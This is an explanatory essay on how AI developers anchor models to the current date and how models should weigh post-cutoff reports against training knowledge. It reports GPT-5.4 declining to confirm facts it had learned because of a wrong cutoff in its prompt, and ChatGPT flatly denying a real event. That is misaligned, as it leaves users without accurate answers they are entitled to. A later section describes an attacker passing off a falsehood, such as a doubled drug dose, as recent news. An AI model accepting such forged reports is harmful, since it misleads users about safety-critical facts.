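Anthropic has used a form of date anchoring in its system prompts for years. *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024), a German-language page that gives the prompt in English, instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would if they were talking to someone from the current date. *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean-language page for a much newer model, uses nearly the same sentence with June 2026 as the cutoff.

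The newer prompt also tells Claude to give its latest information about current officeholders, say that it may be outdated, and suggest a web search. If a user describes an event after Claude's training cutoff that Claude can't check, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it. A model following these rules would not have answered "That didn't happen" when Wired asked about the raid on Venezuela.

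Comparing Claude to a person from the past works better for conversation than for action. Someone in June 2026 who agrees to book a room for "next week" will count from June, but Claude has to count from the user's date. The published prompt gives that date only once, a few lines from the end, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) observed in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*.

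Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of each current prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use other versions, and those would have to address retrieved documents that contradict what the model learned in training.

Anthropic also supplies individual facts. In June 2026, it suspended access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and restored access on 1 July. In its prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes these events and says that Claude shouldn't deny the suspension happened. It also explains that the events came after the model's training data, so Claude knows about them "only from this notice". This gives the model a reason for having no memory of them. The method works for a few facts that a developer expects users to ask about. According to a summary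 on daily.dev, Anthropic removed a similar clarification about the Trump presidency in April 2026, once a model's training data covered it.

OpenAI relies less on the developer. Its *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it in UTC, the international standard time. It recommends adding a date only if the application needs another time zone or a specific date, such as when a policy takes effect. The time zone can matter to a user in California, where it is still the previous day for several hours after midnight UTC. OpenAI also warns against automatically treating a lack of evidence as a factual "no", the error ChatGPT made in its answer about the raid.

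The software company Tabbit reproduces instructions for Gemini 3 Flash that it attributes to Google. Under these instructions, the model should use the current date when it writes search queries. They also include a reminder that the year is 2026 and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists the same cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro. The reminder should help prevent searches with the wrong year, but the model must still infer what may have changed since January 2025.

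Google also cautions in a prompting guide that Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data when the context contradicts real-world facts, such as when the context describes crabs as fictional. Google suggests telling the model that the context is the only source of truth. With that instruction, the model would accept the report of Maduro's capture, but it would also accept a forged one. An anchored model would instead use what it remembers from training to judge the report.

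### Which conflicts can anchoring settle?

Anchoring helps most when the model's knowledge is out of date. It lets the model see how its memory and the report can both be right, and makes the report easier to believe. Without a report, anchoring gives the model a reason to be less sure of its answer but does not supply the new one. In the example with a confidence of 0.72, the remaining 0.28 covers everyone who might have replaced Maduro.

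Reasoning from the date of use helps much less when the document is false. One example is the page that named Germany instead of Brazil as the record holder for World Cup titles. Brazil had five titles in April 2023 and Germany had four. No men's tournament took place between then and June 2026, so a model answering in 2025 could reject the page even though its memory was two years old. Even after the 2026 tournament, Germany could at most have drawn level. To recognize that the page is false, the model needs to know how the record can change as well as the date.

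Usually there is no such constraint. Anchoring helps a forged report of a president's arrest as much as a real one, because both describe something that could have happened since the cutoff. If forgeries are common enough that such a report is only three times as likely to appear when the arrest happened as when it didn't, the anchored model's 89% falls to 54%. The model would have to estimate that ratio from the source and from other reports, because the date doesn't provide it.

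A model may also overgeneralize from anchoring. If it applied the 0.15 rate to every fact, its confidence in its memory of Venezuela's capital would fall to 0.72 after two years, and it would give a report that the capital had moved an 89% probability of being true instead of 20%. An attacker could exploit this by presenting a falsehood as recent news, such as a claim that doctors have doubled the recommended dose of a drug since the model's cutoff. Developers who train models to expect change should therefore also train them on facts that stayed the same and on false reports of change.

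Anchoring is the wrong remedy when the model learned something false in training. Suppose it believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and then reads a correction. It should conclude that the claim was always false. A model that treated every conflict as a change over time might conclude that the Wall used to be visible and no longer is.

Reasoning from the date of use doesn't help with ambiguous names either. Suppose a model learned in training that Georgia's capital is Tbilisi, then reads in a document that it is Atlanta. If the model used the date to explain the difference, it might conclude that Georgia had moved its capital.

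### When the date is wrong or the model doubts it

An anchored model depends on the dates it is given, and these can be wrong. If a developer writes "it is 2026" into a prompt and forgets to update it, the model will be a year behind in 2027. The date can also become outdated during a long task if the system supplies it only at the start.

An error in the cutoff has a similar effect. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt, and declined to confirm later facts. Another user reproduced the behavior and pointed out that OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. A third had obtained news from as late as June 2025 without a web search, so the model was apparently declining to confirm facts it had learned in training.

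The decay formula shows how much this could matter. The model version that dmarkin tested has the date 5 March 2026 in its name. By the formula, the model should have been about 0.91 confident on that day in a memory of who held an office in August 2025. If it dated the memory to June 2024, its confidence would be about 0.75, and it would be too likely to accept a false report that someone else had taken over.

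A model can also have the right date and not believe it, as when Gemini 3 took the date in its prompt for part of a test. If q is the probability it gives to the stated date, and it otherwise assumes that it is still at its cutoff, its confidence in a two-year-old memory of an officeholder will be

0.72q + 0.99(1 − q)

When q is 0.08, this comes to 0.97, so the model will discount the report of Maduro's capture nearly as much as it would without the stated date.

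A model can avoid some of this conflict by expecting from the start that people will use it after its cutoff. Suppose it doesn't know the current date and considers gaps of six months, one year and two years since its cutoff equally likely. Its confidence that the remembered officeholder is still in office should then be the average of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.72, or about 0.82. That is low enough to justify a search before it books the hotel room.
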